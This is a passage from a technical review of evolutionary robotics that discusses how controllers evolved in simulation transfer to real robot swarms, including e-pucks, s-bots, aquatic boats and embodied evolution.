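The explanation came two years later from Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*. Noise that is present in every trial is itself a dependable feature of the simulated world, and a search can exploit it like any other. What a controller cannot exploit is a feature that changes from one trial to the next. On this basis he proposed what he called minimal simulations:

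1. Choose the few facts about the robot and its surroundings that the behaviour really needs, and model them, roughly if necessary.
2. Vary everything else in the simulation at random between trials, so widely that a controller does best to ignore it.
3. Vary the modelled facts between trials too, by about as much as the model might be wrong.
4. Trust only the controllers that score well on practically every trial.

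Jakobi's example was a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. A lamp shone from one side as the robot drove down the corridor, and the robot had to turn towards that side at the junction. His simulation replaced the maze with two endless straight corridors. The robot drove down the first, and after a set distance the program turned it through 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second. A Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so nearly everywhere in a real maze it gets the readings it would get in an endless corridor. The exception is the wall behind the robot at the junction, which is continuous in the simulation but has an opening in reality. The program returned high, low or random readings for that wall, depending on the trial, and the controllers that succeeded consistently did not depend on those readings.

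The simulation varied the width of the corridors between 13 and 23 cm, the length of the first corridor between 40 and 60 cm, and the length of the lit stretch between 2 and 12 cm. It took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. Controllers that worked reliably in simulation solved the real maze robustly.

The method shifts the work from measuring the robot to deciding what to vary, which is also difficult. Jakobi admitted that the features with no basis in reality can be subtle and hard to spot. Too little variation leaves controllers something to exploit, and too much prevents any from succeeding. Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no general way to choose what to vary or how much, so a designer may need many experiments to tune the simulator. They doubt that anyone would know how to apply noise to a legged robot.

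### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Their alternative, which they call the transferability approach, leaves the simulator as it is and steers the search away from the regions where it errs. Besides its simulated score, each candidate gets a second score, a prediction of how closely the real robot would follow its simulated path. The search then looks for controllers that do well on both. The prediction comes from a handful of tests on the real robot:

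1. Run a few candidates on the robot and compare each real path with the simulated one.
2. For any new candidate, estimate the mismatch from the tested candidates that behave most like it in simulation. For the walking robot, "like" meant a similar distance covered, average body height and final heading.
3. Every 20 generations, test the candidate that differs most from the rest of the population, and update the estimates.
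4. At the end, take the best simulated score among the candidates whose predicted match is good enough.

Evolution with 40 candidates, 200 generations and about ten tests on the real robot produced gaits that covered nearly the same distance on the robot as in simulation. These gaits also went further on the robot than those from any competing method, including evolution directly on the robot with 20 tests, and simulation followed by ten steps of fine-tuning on the robot. Both maps contained better gaits, which covered about 1,500 mm, but the method selected gaits that covered less distance and were more predictable.

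According to Mouret and colleagues, predicting the mismatch between simulation and reality is easier than predicting performance, because a crude rule such as "very fast gaits don't transfer" may be enough. But the tests took little effort, and the search space had two dimensions. For a swarm, each real test means charging, placing and running all the robots, and the simulation also has to match every encounter between them. In 2021, Hasselmann and colleagues knew of no use of the method in swarm robotics. The method also violates strict off-line design, because it needs the robots during the search.

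### Three robots in a line

Quinn, Smith and colleagues (2002) applied minimal simulation to robot groups early on. In *Evolving Formation Movement for a Homogeneous Multi-Robot System*, they evolved one neural network for three identical wheeled robots, each about 17 cm square. The robots had to move one metre as a group, in any formation, without colliding or losing one another. Each had only four infrared sensors, two at the front and two at the back. A robot could detect its own infrared light reflected from another robot up to about 18 cm away, and another robot's beam from up to about 30 cm away, but it could not tell the two apart from a sensor reading. A robot more than two body lengths from the others could not detect them.

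The score for one trial was

$$P\sum_{t} f_t\,\bigl(1-\tanh(s_t/20)\bigr),$$

where $f_t$ is any new distance in centimetres that the group's centre has gained from its start, $s_t$ is how far the most wayward robot is out of range, and $P$ falls from 1 to 0.5 as collisions rise from none to 20. A group that gains 1 cm while one robot is 20 cm out of range earns 0.24 instead of 1. A group with ten collisions loses a quarter of its total. Evolution set the size and wiring of the network as well as its weights, and the neurons had a simple form of memory.

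The three robots were hand-built, with slightly different motor speeds and sensor positions. Quinn and colleagues worried that a controller might suit one robot and not the others, or might come to depend on the particular differences among these three. They therefore gave each starting position its own random set of motor responses, sensor angles and noise levels. All candidates in a generation faced the same sets, which changed for the next generation.

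The journal account, *Evolving controllers for a homogeneous system of physical robots*, describes ten evolutionary runs. The researchers stopped four early because they looked unpromising. They retested the best controller from each of the other six in 5,000 simulated trials, and the average scores out of 100 were 99.7, 99.2, 98.5, 95.0, 93.0 and 89.8. The top controller then succeeded in all 100 consecutive trials on the robots, which started from random positions. The second and third controllers also transferred without visible loss, though they were tested less systematically. The other three did noticeably worse on the robots.

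This is what Jakobi's theory predicts. Even the weakest of the six had a perfect score in at least half of its simulated trials. A minority of bad trials lowered its average, and they were a warning that it had not adapted to the full range of variation. A controller's worst simulated trials are therefore worth checking as well as its average. The 100 out of 100 result also needs to be read with care, since it describes the best of ten attempts, for one task, using a simulator built for that task.

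The evolved robots cooperated without assigned roles. They travelled in a line at about 1 cm per second, with the front robot driving backwards so that it faced the middle one. If someone removed the rear robot, the other two stopped travelling but stayed in position, facing each other, and the group set off again when the rear robot returned. If someone turned the middle robot round, the line moved off the other way, and the front and rear robots swapped roles. Each robot's role therefore depended on its position in the line. To form the line, a lone robot drove in small circles until it sensed another and turned towards it. When two robots came face to face, they held each other in place, and the third then joined behind one of them.

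The robots coordinated almost entirely by sensing each other's infrared beams directly. An engineer would normally treat these beams as interference, but the evolutionary search did not rule them out, and they could be sensed from twice as far away as the intended signal.

### Robots joined together

The other early success was with the s-bots, for which a ten-weight network had made four connected robots agree on a direction in simulation. *Coordinated motion*, a page by SWARM-BOTS, the project that built the robots, reports that four real s-bots in a line covered 85% of the maximum possible distance with an evolved controller of this kind, compared with 91% in simulation. With a related controller that SWARM-BOTS had evolved to avoid holes, four robots in a square found a common direction in all ten trials.

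The controller could not be transferred to the robots without one manual fix. An s-bot's upper body can rotate freely on its tracks in simulation, but the wiring limits the rotation on the real robot. The engineers kept the network unchanged and altered its connections to the robot's body. Whenever the upper body reached its limit, the robot switched which end it treated as the front and converted the sensor readings to match, and the same network then steered away from the limit.

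The same network also worked on robots with loose grips, and four robots holding an object between them carried it along. Four robots in a square crossed a gap 10 cm wide, nearly the diameter of one s-bot. *Self-organized coordinated motion in groups of physically connected robots* (Baldassarre, Trianni and Nolfi, 2007) reports that the real robots performed comparably to simulation in all the conditions tested, including groups of other sizes and shapes.

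This transfer went so smoothly partly because the pull sensor lets any robot that drifts off course sense it at once. Jakobi had pointed out that behaviours which keep correcting themselves tolerate a poor simulator better than those that act once without correction. The physical connection probably helps too, because joined robots cannot lose each other and meet only in the way the simulator had modelled. Free-moving robots in a crowd have neither the pull sensor's feedback nor a physical connection.

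### Nine kinds of neuroevolution on five tasks

The early successes leave open how often neuroevolution works when nobody adapts the simulator, the sensors or the score to the task. Hasselmann and colleagues set out to measure this, and they knew of no earlier study that had compared neuroevolution methods on several tasks with real robots. They took nine variants:

- EvoStick, the basic method with 50 weights
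- CMA-ES, once with the same 50 weights and once with a hidden layer, which raises the number to about 350
- xNES, a close relative of CMA-ES with a more principled way of adjusting its probability distribution, again with both networks
- NEAT, in four versions: each of two standard settings, starting either with every input connected to the wheels or with none.

The two baselines were Chocolate and a random walk, in which a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on. A design method must beat the random walk to count as successful.

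Twenty e-pucks worked in an arena of 4.91 square metres on five tasks, one of which was the gathering task with two black patches.

| Task | What the robots must do | Score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR-AGGREGATION | Gather on one of two black patches | Robots on the fuller patch, summed over the run | 180 s |
| HOMING | Gather on a black patch at the far end | Robots on the patch at the final moment | 120 s |
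| FORAGING | Travel between black food patches and a white nest | Number of round trips | 180 s |
| SHELTER | Gather in a shelter with walls on three sides | Robots inside, summed over the run | 180 s |
| DIRECTIONAL-GATE | Pass through a gate from north to south | Passages in the right direction minus those in the wrong one | 120 s |

Each method designed ten controllers per task, using 200,000 simulated runs for each controller. This produced 450 evolved networks and 50 of Chocolate's finite-state machines, a much larger sample than in IRIDIA's earlier contest, and took 100 million simulated runs in total. The controllers ran on the robots unchanged. The simulator included noise and random starting conditions, the usual precautions against the reality gap.

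In simulation, every method did significantly better than the random walk. The networks were about as good as Chocolate's machines and sometimes better. In many cases, the simulated scores were higher than any method achieved on the real robots.

On the robots, the random walk scored about the same as in simulation, and Chocolate lost some of its performance. All nine neuroevolution methods lost much more, did significantly worse than Chocolate, and ended up only marginally better than the random walk. The small differences among the nine in simulation disappeared. Neither the more sophisticated search of CMA-ES and xNES nor NEAT's ability to change the network's wiring gave any practical advantage over EvoStick.

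The videos and recorded paths show part of what went wrong. Simulated robots followed each other in neat circles, while some of the real ones drove squashed, irregular loops, probably because their motors and sensors differed slightly. The difference was most noticeable in FORAGING and DIRECTIONAL-GATE. The more the real robots crowded together, the more irregular their paths became and the more they stuck to each other and to the walls.

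### Was the simulator fair?

Hasselmann and colleagues blame the design methods more than the simulator. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The random walk did as well on the robots as in simulation. Nothing had optimised it, so it had no chance to overfit, and its stable score indicates that the simulator is reasonably faithful.
2. Chocolate did well on the robots, so the tasks were feasible with these robots, this simulator and this budget.
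3. The networks did well in simulation, so their searches had enough runs.
4. All the methods faced the same differences between simulator and reality but lost very different amounts. How much a controller loses must therefore depend on how the method designs it.
5. Chocolate lost less because its smaller design space leaves less room to overfit, as in the bias-variance account of the earlier contest.

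Steps two to four are solid. The first is weaker than it looks, because the random walk does not use the floor, the light or the neighbours' positions, and is not designed to bring robots together. Its stable score is therefore weak evidence about how the simulator handles crowds. The recordings show that the simulator is least accurate in those conditions, which three of the five tasks required. Chocolate provides better evidence, because its state machines had to gather robots and use the same sensors.

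The expert design of Chocolate's parts, especially their built-in obstacle avoidance, offers a rival explanation for the fifth step. A robot that always turns away from obstacles is seldom pressed against another robot, so the simulator's poor model of contact may hardly affect it. If so, the content of the parts matters more than their number. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because Chocolate differs from the networks in both respects. Evolving networks on top of a fixed obstacle-avoidance routine could help separate them.

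Comparing the networks gives a weak test of the size explanation. If a larger design space overfits more, the networks with 350 weights should have lost more performance than those with 50. All of them did about equally badly, but they were so close to the random walk that there was little room for a difference to show.

The size explanation fits Quinn's robots less well. Their networks had no fixed limit on neurons or connections, and the best one succeeded in all 100 trials. However, their simulator changed between trials, including the differences between robots. The simulator in the 2021 experiments treated all 20 e-pucks as identical, and Hasselmann and colleagues suspect that differences between the real e-pucks spoiled the circular paths. It seems that overfitting can be prevented in at least two ways, by limiting the behaviours a controller can express, as Chocolate does, or by limiting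 the simulator features it can rely on, as Jakobi proposed. The 2021 study is strong evidence that ordinary noise is not enough, but it did not test the full version of Jakobi's method.

Quinn's experiment is also hard to compare directly with that of Hasselmann and colleagues. The robots, task and group size were all different, and three robots in an empty space get stuck far less than 20 in a walled arena. The definitions of success differ too. Jakobi considers a controller to have crossed the gap if the robot does the task at all, even if less well than in simulation, while Hasselmann and colleagues measured how much performance was lost. By Jakobi's definition, some of their networks might count as modest successes, but a random walk does nearly as well.

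The study was also limited to one type of robot and one simulator, and it again came from IRIDIA, though evolved networks did transfer to boats in open water. Hasselmann and colleagues deliberately did not tune any method for a particular task, because a method that needs an expert to adjust it for every task is not fully automatic. The result therefore applies to neuroevolution as an off-the-shelf tool. A team with one task, time to study its robots and permission to correct the simulator could well do better, as the s-bot engineers did by swapping front and back.

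Hasselmann and colleagues argue against relying on such corrections. Fixing the simulator after watching particular controllers fail may help only those controllers on those tasks, and it brings back the human judgement and robot tests that the process was supposed to avoid. They think the most promising direction is regularisation, a group of techniques that stop a learning system from fitting its training data too closely, but they did not try it in this study. One such technique is early stopping, which ends the search before the controllers have had time to adapt to the simulator's quirks. They cite earlier results suggesting that early stopping could help swarms. They also mention a hybrid in which evolution in simulation sets the rules by which a network learns, and the robots then adjust the weights while they work.

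### New robots and new simulators

Controllers that overfit to one simulated robot should also perform worse on a different robot. Simulated tests with the e-puck and the larger Mercator had already suggested this for EvoStick's networks. In *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues (2024) compared keeping the old controller with running the design method again when a group gets new robots with equivalent abilities. The old controllers may work, but running the method again gave better performance. An automatic method makes this practical because a new design takes computer time instead of weeks of an expert's work. The result also suggests reusing the method, with a simulator for each robot, rather than the controller.

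Cooperation by signalling might transfer especially poorly, because a signal is useful only if the receiver can act on it. Two studies from 2026 tested this by moving evolved controllers from a two-dimensional simulator without realistic physics to a three-dimensional one with friction, inertia and collisions. In *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (2026), Montes-Gonzalez moved two simulated e-puck robots that had evolved together to find food and signal to each other, without changing their network weights. He did have to repair the layer between the network and the wheels. In the first version, for instance, the robots kept rolling forward as they turned, and also slid along the walls.

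Even after the repairs, robot A reached the food, meaning it came within 8 cm, in 1 of 30 runs, and robot B never did. Judging by the recorded scores, A came within 9 cm in seven other runs, so its single success understates how well its controller transferred. B never got closer than about 20 cm. When Montes-Gonzalez altered B's input so that a signal also indicated the sender's direction, B got closer to the food in seven runs and slightly further away in four, but it still never arrived because it could not navigate. The study covers one pair of controllers and gives no success rate for the original simulator, so it cannot show exactly how much performance fell in the move to real robots.

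In the second study, Montes-Gonzalez's *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026), evolution continued in the three-dimensional simulator, with 150 generations in the final stage. Robot A now reached the food in 49.8% of 500 runs and robot B in 71.2%, whereas both had succeeded almost every time in the two-dimensional simulator. In a separate set of runs, lengthening each run from about 8 to 25 simulated seconds raised A's success rate from 15.7% to 52.7% and B's from 21.0% to 72.7%, with no sign of levelling off.

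Further evolution restored much of the ability to find food, but the signal no longer seemed to matter for it. With signalling switched off, A succeeded in 49.0% of runs and B in 73.4%, and chance could easily explain the differences from their results with signalling on. Stuck robots got free at 12.2% of decision points when they heard a signal and at 1.5% when they did not. This is only a correlation, since a robot signals only after it has reached the food, and those moments may differ in other ways. Both studies took place entirely in simulation. They show that evolved cooperation can depend on the physics it evolved in, so it may not carry over to real robots, but neither study tested this.

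Newer work on physical swarms has mostly taken other approaches. Mattson's group used a deliberately pessimistic simulator to transfer controllers to robots, but those controllers had just four numbers. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) describes networks that learn to imitate demonstrations from people or from other trained controllers. On real TurtleBot 4 robots, nearly all of them produced recognisable behaviours, although one that should have spread the robots out gathered them instead. The robots have a built-in safety layer, missing from the simulation, that slows them or turns them away when something is close. Performance hardly dropped on tasks in which robots rarely met, and on one that involved controlling speed the robots did better than in simulation. As with the e-pucks, problems arose when robots came close to one another.

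*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of robotics as a whole, still treats the gap as unsolved. For evolved networks in swarms, nobody seems to have published the obvious follow-up to the 2021 experiments, which would repeat the five tasks on real e-pucks using networks evolved with early stopping, or with simulated robots that differ from one another and change from trial to trial.

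## A trial in open water, and why its result differs from the laboratory's

Evolved networks have also run outdoors, with a much better result than on the e-pucks. In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2016), Duarte, Costa and colleagues evolved controllers in simulation and ran them on up to ten small boats in a Lisbon basin that opens onto the river Tagus. The boats performed about as well as in simulation on most tasks. Duarte and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of a swarm with evolved controllers outside the laboratory.

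### The boats and their simulator

Each boat was 60 cm long, cost about 300 euros and had a top speed of 1.7 m/s. It carried a GPS receiver, a compass, a small computer and a Wi-Fi radio, and once a second it broadcast its position to any boat within about 40 m. Ten times a second, a neural network set the boat's forward speed and turning rate.

Software on the boat converted the GPS positions into a few numbers, which the network received instead of raw sensor readings. The numbers were the distance to the nearest boat in each of four directions, the distance and angle to a target point, and the distance to the edge of the working area in each direction.

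The two-dimensional simulator represented each boat as a disc with a position and a heading. Duarte and colleagues drove one real boat at many combinations of motor speeds and fitted the simulated motion to the measurements. They left out fluid dynamics because the search needed so many runs that a detailed simulation would have been too slow.

To make up for this crude model, they added noise. *Engineering Evolutionary Control for Real-world Robotic Systems* (Duarte, 2016), a doctoral thesis about the same boats, lists the amounts. Simulated GPS readings were up to 1.8 m out and compass readings up to 10 degrees, with new errors at every step. The motors responded half a second late. Each boat had its own random speed error of up to 10%, which lasted for the whole trial, and a current of up to 0.1 m/s pushed all the boats in a random direction. The number of boats, between five and ten,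 and their starting positions also varied from trial to trial. Much of this follows Jakobi's advice to vary between trials whatever the designer cannot know exactly. The variation includes differences between individual robots, which the e-puck simulator left out.

For each task, the researchers ran NEAT ten times with its default settings. Each search lasted 100 generations, or 400 for the hardest task, with 150 candidates per generation and ten trials per candidate. That makes 150,000 simulated runs per search, or 600,000 for the hardest task, compared with the 200,000 that Hasselmann and colleagues allowed. The researchers then retested the best candidate of each generation in 100 more simulations, kept the best network from each search, and tested the top three of these ten in open water.

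### A score for clustering, and a penalty for near misses

The four tasks were homing (travelling together to a target point), dispersion (keeping 20 m from the nearest neighbour), clustering, and monitoring an area by passing over it repeatedly. For clustering, the score was

$$F = S\cdot\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\dfrac{R-c_t}{R-1}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t},$$

where $R$ is the number of boats and $c_t$ the number of clusters at time step $t$. Two boats less than 7 m apart belong to the same cluster. The inner fraction is 1 when all the boats are in one cluster and 0 when every boat is alone, so eight boats in two clusters earn 6/7. As in Gauci's gathering score, the factor $t$ gives late steps more weight, so the second half of a trial contributes about three-quarters of the total. This favours groups that end up together, even if they took a while to find one another.

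The factor $S$, which appears in all four scores, penalises boats for coming too close:

$$S = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\min(3,\,d_{\min})}{3},$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance in metres between any two boats at any time in the trial. If two boats pass within 1 m of each other just once, $S$ falls to 0.4 and the group loses 60% of its score for the whole trial. Boats in a cluster therefore had to stay within 7 m of a neighbour but at least 3 m away, which is five boat lengths. On this definition, a cluster is a loose group in which the boats never touch.

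According to the thesis, the designers typically needed two or three versions of the score formula for each task, because the search kept finding local optima that nobody had foreseen. This happened even though these were standard tasks and earlier studies had already published scores for them.

### Results on the water

The main tests took four days, in winds of 15 to 40 km/h. The boats drifted at 0.2 m/s on average, twice the speed of the strongest current in the simulator, so conditions were harsher than those the networks had evolved in.

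In the homing test, eight boats had to reach four target points in turn, each 40 m from the last, with a new target every 60 seconds. All three controllers completed the test without collisions. The boats reached the targets at about the same times as in simulation, then circled slowly at an average distance of about 10 m. One controller did better on the water than in simulation.

Dispersion transferred worst from simulation to the water. Eight boats started inside a square of 28 by 28 m and had 90 seconds to spread out. In simulation, all three controllers ended with an average error of about 1 m from the target distance. On the water, the best controller's error was about 2 m, and the other two were considerably worse. The networks held a boat in place by driving it in small, slow circles, but the circles were larger on the water, so the boats moved out of position. The e-pucks' circular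 paths had failed similarly.

Clustering depended heavily on where the boats started, both on the water and in simulation. Boats that started far from the others sometimes formed a separate cluster because they were out of radio range. One controller brought all eight boats together in two of three runs, better than in simulation. Another did worse than in simulation, and the third did about the same.

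For the monitoring task, the researchers tested only the best controller, since the other two behaved much like it. Eight boats had five minutes to cover one hectare, which was a square, a rectangle or an L-shape in separate runs. The score was significantly higher on the water than in simulation because some of the real boats were faster than their simulated versions and so covered more ground. The simulator was inaccurate here too, but this time it underestimated the boats' performance. In the L-shaped area, the boats reached every part but covered some parts less often than others.

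### Adding, removing and losing boats

Duarte and colleagues tested how the controllers that had done best on the real boats coped with changes in the group. With the best clustering controller, four boats formed a single cluster in all three runs, and six or eight boats did so in two of three. In a dispersion test, four boats had already spread out when four more drove into the middle of the group. Once the newcomers started the dispersion behaviour, all eight moved apart, and the error fell over the next minute. No simulated trial had included boats arriving partway through.

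In a 15-minute monitoring run with eight boats, the researchers took four boats out after five minutes and put two back after ten. Coverage fell and then rose roughly in proportion to the number of boats.

The boats also had unplanned faults. Motors cut out temporarily, leaving a boat stationary or going round in circles, and GPS readings were often wrong. At times the fastest boat in the monitoring task was 0.6 m/s faster than the slowest, compared with a difference of 0.1 m/s in simulation. The simulator did not include motor failures, yet the group usually carried on. This is perhaps the most encouraging result of the trial, although the researchers only observed the faults as they happened and did not measure their effect systematically.

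### A temperature map

The last demonstration was an 11-minute mission to map the water temperature in a 100 m by 100 m square. The boats spent two minutes travelling to the area, one dispersing, three monitoring, three clustering and two returning. By the end of the monitoring phase, the estimated error of the map was below 0.14 °C everywhere except in the corners, where it was below 0.24 °C.

Evolution produced each behaviour, but people chose the order and the durations. Every boat switched behaviour at set times, whatever the others were doing, so a group that had not finished dispersing would have started monitoring anyway. Duarte and colleagues write that a single score for the whole mission was hard to design, and that earlier work had shown that standard evolution struggles with tasks that have several stages.

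### Few runs and no baseline

The main comparison rests on about 24 runs: three for homing, nine each for dispersion and clustering, and three for monitoring. Each homing controller ran only once. Each clustering controller ran only three times, so one unlucky starting position can decide whether it looks better or worse than in simulation. *Application of Swarm Robotics Systems to Marine Environmental Monitoring* (Duarte, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) also reports five-minute runs with eight boats in the same three shapes, but these appear to be the same runs and so add little independent evidence. The larger tests in that paper, with up to 50 boats over about 600 hectares, were simulated, with a radio range of 250 m.

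A more serious gap is that nobody ran a hand-written controller or a random walk on the boats as a baseline. The e-pucks' random walk showed that a controller can behave much the same in simulation and reality without being any good. Boats driving at random inside the boundary might also have covered much of a hectare in five minutes. Homing is stronger evidence, because boats driving at random would be unlikely to reach four targets on schedule.

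Homing is also the easiest task to write a rule for by hand, because the network received the target's direction and distance as inputs. Hand-written rules had already worked outdoors on a harder platform. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) describes ten flying robots that flocked, followed a target and flew in formation, using GPS and no central computer. The boat trial therefore shows that evolved networks can work outdoors, but not that the tasks needed evolution.

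The trial took place at one site over a few days. Waves in open sea, other vessels or a season of wear on the motors could all have changed the result.

### How the boats' conditions differed from the e-pucks'

The boats and the e-pucks differed in almost every respect that could affect the reality gap.

| Condition | Boats | E-pucks (Hasselmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about neighbours | Positions from GPS, shared by radio up to 40 m | Infrared sensing and local signals |
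| Space per robot | 1,250 m² in the monitoring task | About 0.25 m² |
| Contact between robots | Heavily penalised by the score | Frequent, and more so in gathering tasks |
| Differences between robots in simulation | Yes, new in every trial | No |
| Score | Revised for each task until the search worked | Fixed for each task, with no tuning of the methods |
| Controllers tested on robots | Best one or three of ten | All ten |
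| Baselines | None | Chocolate and a random walk |

No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so any explanation of the conflict is an inference.

Crowding is probably the most important factor. Each boat had an area of about 3,500 squares with sides as long as the boat, while each e-puck had about 50 squares with sides as long as the e-puck. Collisions and sticking are hard to simulate, but the boats were scored in a way that kept them away from both, so the simulator's worst errors hardly matter. The e-puck recordings fit this explanation.

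The type of simulator error may matter as much as its size, because a search can exploit only errors that favour some candidates over others. If real boats are faster than simulated ones, every monitoring controller gains, and the ranking of the candidates barely changes. But a simulator that makes small circles too easy favours networks that rely on them. The networks relied on small circles in the dispersion task, which had the largest loss.

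Shared GPS positions probably helped too. A GPS error of a metre or two is small compared with a target distance of 20 m, and it does not depend on how the boats are arranged. A boat that drifts off course can also use its next position reading to correct itself. But good position information is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The three robots of Quinn and colleagues had only infrared sensors, and their best controller succeeded every time. In Scheper and de Croon's experiment with flying robots, one of the controllers failed despite precise positions.

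The effect of the designers' work on each task is harder to judge. Revising a score until the search succeeds in simulation makes good simulated behaviour more likely, but it does not directly make that behaviour transfer to real robots. However, a penalty for near misses is the sort of term that a designer adds after thinking about real hardware. The e-puck comparison deliberately excluded such task-specific adjustments. *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots* describes EvoStick as, to its authors' knowledge, the only neuroevolution method for swarms that had by then been tested on several tasks without being changed for each one.

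Choosing the best three of ten networks must have raised the scores in simulation, but it is less clear whether it improved transfer. Quinn's best controllers in simulation also transferred best, but the three dispersion controllers scored almost the same in simulation and very differently on the water. For the tests with changing group sizes, the researchers chose controllers by their results on the real boats, which favours networks that transfer.

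### How an experiment could separate the causes

Scheper and de Croon (2017) give an example of a controlled comparison in *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics*. Three identical quadrotors had to form a triangle with sides of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3 m in an indoor arena whose cameras measured their positions. No quadrotor had a fixed place in the triangle, which makes the rule hard to write by hand.

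The researchers evolved two kinds of network for this task. One controlled the rotors directly, so it had to keep the quadrotor stable as well as find its place. The other only chose a velocity, and a conventional control program worked out what the rotors had to do. Both formed the triangle in simulation, but only the network that chose velocities worked on the real quadrotors. Because the robots and the task were the same, the difference must come largely from what the network had to control. The network that failed also had accurate positions, which is a reason not to credit the boats' success to GPS alone.

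A similar experiment could test the two most likely explanations for the boats' success. Twenty e-pucks would perform the gathering task with two black patches under four conditions. They would use either their own sensors or positions measured by an overhead camera and sent only to nearby robots, in either the original arena or one ten times larger. For each condition, EvoStick and Chocolate would each design ten controllers, every controller would run once on the robots, and the random walk would run ten times. This would require 120 robot runs, whereas the 2021 study involved 500 designed controllers.

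If crowding is the main cause, the networks should lose much less performance in the larger arena with either kind of sensing. If sensing is the main cause, camera positions should help even in the small arena. Testing all ten networks would also show how much better the results look when only the best three are reported. The patches would still force the robots together, so the experiment should include a task such as dispersion, in which robots keep apart. One further version could vary the robots in the simulator, and another could let a designer revise the score. For the boats, the most useful addition would be to test a random walk and a hand-written controller on the same four tasks.

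### Later outdoor trials

Outdoor tests of evolved controllers seem to have remained rare. The thesis describes one more with the same boats. Five of them guarded a 100 by 100 m square while an intruder boat crossed it four times. A hand-written finite-state machine switched each boat between travelling to the area, monitoring it, chasing the intruder and returning to recharge, and an evolved network carried out each behaviour. A boat joined the chase only if fewer than three others were closer to the intruder.

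In three repetitions, the boats found the intruder on all 12 crossings and kept it within range for 68% of the time it spent in the area, compared with 66% in simulation. This arrangement resembles Chocolate's, except that here evolution produced the parts and a person assembled them. Duarte argues that it also makes the reality gap easier to deal with, because engineers can test each part on the robots and redo only the ones that fail. The thesis also reports a simulation of 1,000 boats patrolling the coast of Lampedusa, but there was no trial on the water at that scale.

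Ten years after the Lisbon trial, Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, put evolved networks on up to eight robot boats on a river. The boats had to reach 40 simulated swimmers in an area of 100 by 60 m. Each boat had its own network, which evolved in its own population of 50, so unlike the boats in Lisbon, they were not interchangeable. The team's score $G$ was the number of swimmers reached, and boat $i$ received the credit

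$$D_i = G - G_{-i},$$

where $G_{-i}$ is the score the team would have had without that boat. If two boats reach the same swimmer, neither gets credit for it, because the other boat would have got there anyway. Selection therefore favours boats that spread out. Each network trained on 20 random arrangements of swimmers, so it could not simply memorise one.

Gonzalez and colleagues combined the evolved network with separate safety measures. For every possible heading and speed, the boat added up weighted scores from the evolved network, the maritime right-of-way rules and a rule for staying inside the area, then took the option with the highest total. A separate program could override the motors to keep boats at least 13 m apart, because the current could push them into each other. Eight boats performed well on the mission without colliding. The lack of collisions is evidence for the whole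 system rather than for the networks, since the override program was there to prevent them. The study also defines a hand-written alternative to the evolved network, in which a boat heads for the average position of the swimmers it senses.

Other outdoor groups still use hand-written rules. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) reports outdoor flights near Bordeaux with a controller modelled on animal flocks, including some in which another drone headed for the middle of the group. The researchers repeated every scenario in simulation, using a model of the drones' motion fitted to real flights. Evolved controllers for large groups are mostly tested only in simulation. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* uses simulation to test how well its evolved controllers cope with failures,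 new surroundings and larger groups, on the grounds that such experiments are hard to carry out with physical robots.

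## Evolution carried out on the robots themselves

The boats in both river trials ran controllers that had been evolved before the robots started work. This requires designers to know the robots and their surroundings well enough to simulate them. Some researchers argue that when nobody knows in advance what the robots will meet, the robots should keep evolving their controllers where they work. Evolution then uses no simulator, so it cannot overfit one and the reality gap does not arise. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* adds that such robots could also adapt if their task or surroundings change.

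Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, named the approach and were the first to make it work on a group of physical robots. They concede that if the robots evolve in a test pen and then work somewhere else, the designer still has to know which features of the pen matter. The case for this approach is strongest when the robots evolve where they will work.

### What each robot does

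The review gives a general algorithm, which every robot runs for itself:

1. Start with a controller, usually a neural network with random weights.
2. Drive around under that controller and, if there is a task, keep score.
3. On coming within range of another robot, send it the weights, and store any weights it sends.
4. After a fixed time, or when some event occurs, choose among the stored sets of weights.
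5. Change the chosen weights slightly at random, load them in place of the old ones, and return to step 2.

The population of controllers is spread across the robots instead of being held on one computer, and the robots do not need to be synchronised. If each robot carries one controller, a group of 20 robots has a population of 20, compared with 100 in EvoStick. Some versions store several controllers in each robot and test them in turn.

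### Selection by score and selection by spread

In step 4, a robot can choose the weights with the best score, for instance those that led to the most collected objects or the fewest collisions.

A robot can also choose at random among the controllers it receives. Selection still occurs, because a controller that leads its robot to meet more others is copied more often. Suppose that in a large, well-mixed group, one robot in 100 has a controller that leads it to meet ten others in its lifetime, while the rest meet five. The ratio of the rare controller to the common one then doubles every generation, from 1:99 to 128:99 after seven generations, so the rare controller becomes the majority without ever being scored. Only the surroundings determine which controllers spread. According to the review, Bredeche and Montanier used this method to obtain robots that could sustain themselves, and Steyven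 and co-workers produced a range of behaviours by changing how much energy the environment offered and what it was worth.

This effect is also a problem for an engineer who wants the robots to do a particular job, because it operates even when the robots choose by score. If the job is to disperse, for example, robots that are good at keeping apart seldom meet, so their weights seldom spread, while those that bunch together pass theirs on. The review warns of similar conflicts when a task is risky or uses up resources that the robots need to survive. Haasdijk and co-workers shifted the balance to some extent by changing how easily robots transmit their weights.

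### Eight robots and a lamp

Watson and colleagues built eight robots, each 12 cm across, and put them in a pen of 1.3 by 2 m with a lamp in the middle. The task was to reach the lamp. When a robot got there, a built-in routine drove it to a random place at the edge of the pen to start again. The network had one input that registered which of two light sensors received more light, one constant input, and two outputs for the wheels. Each of its four weights was a whole number from −8 to 7.

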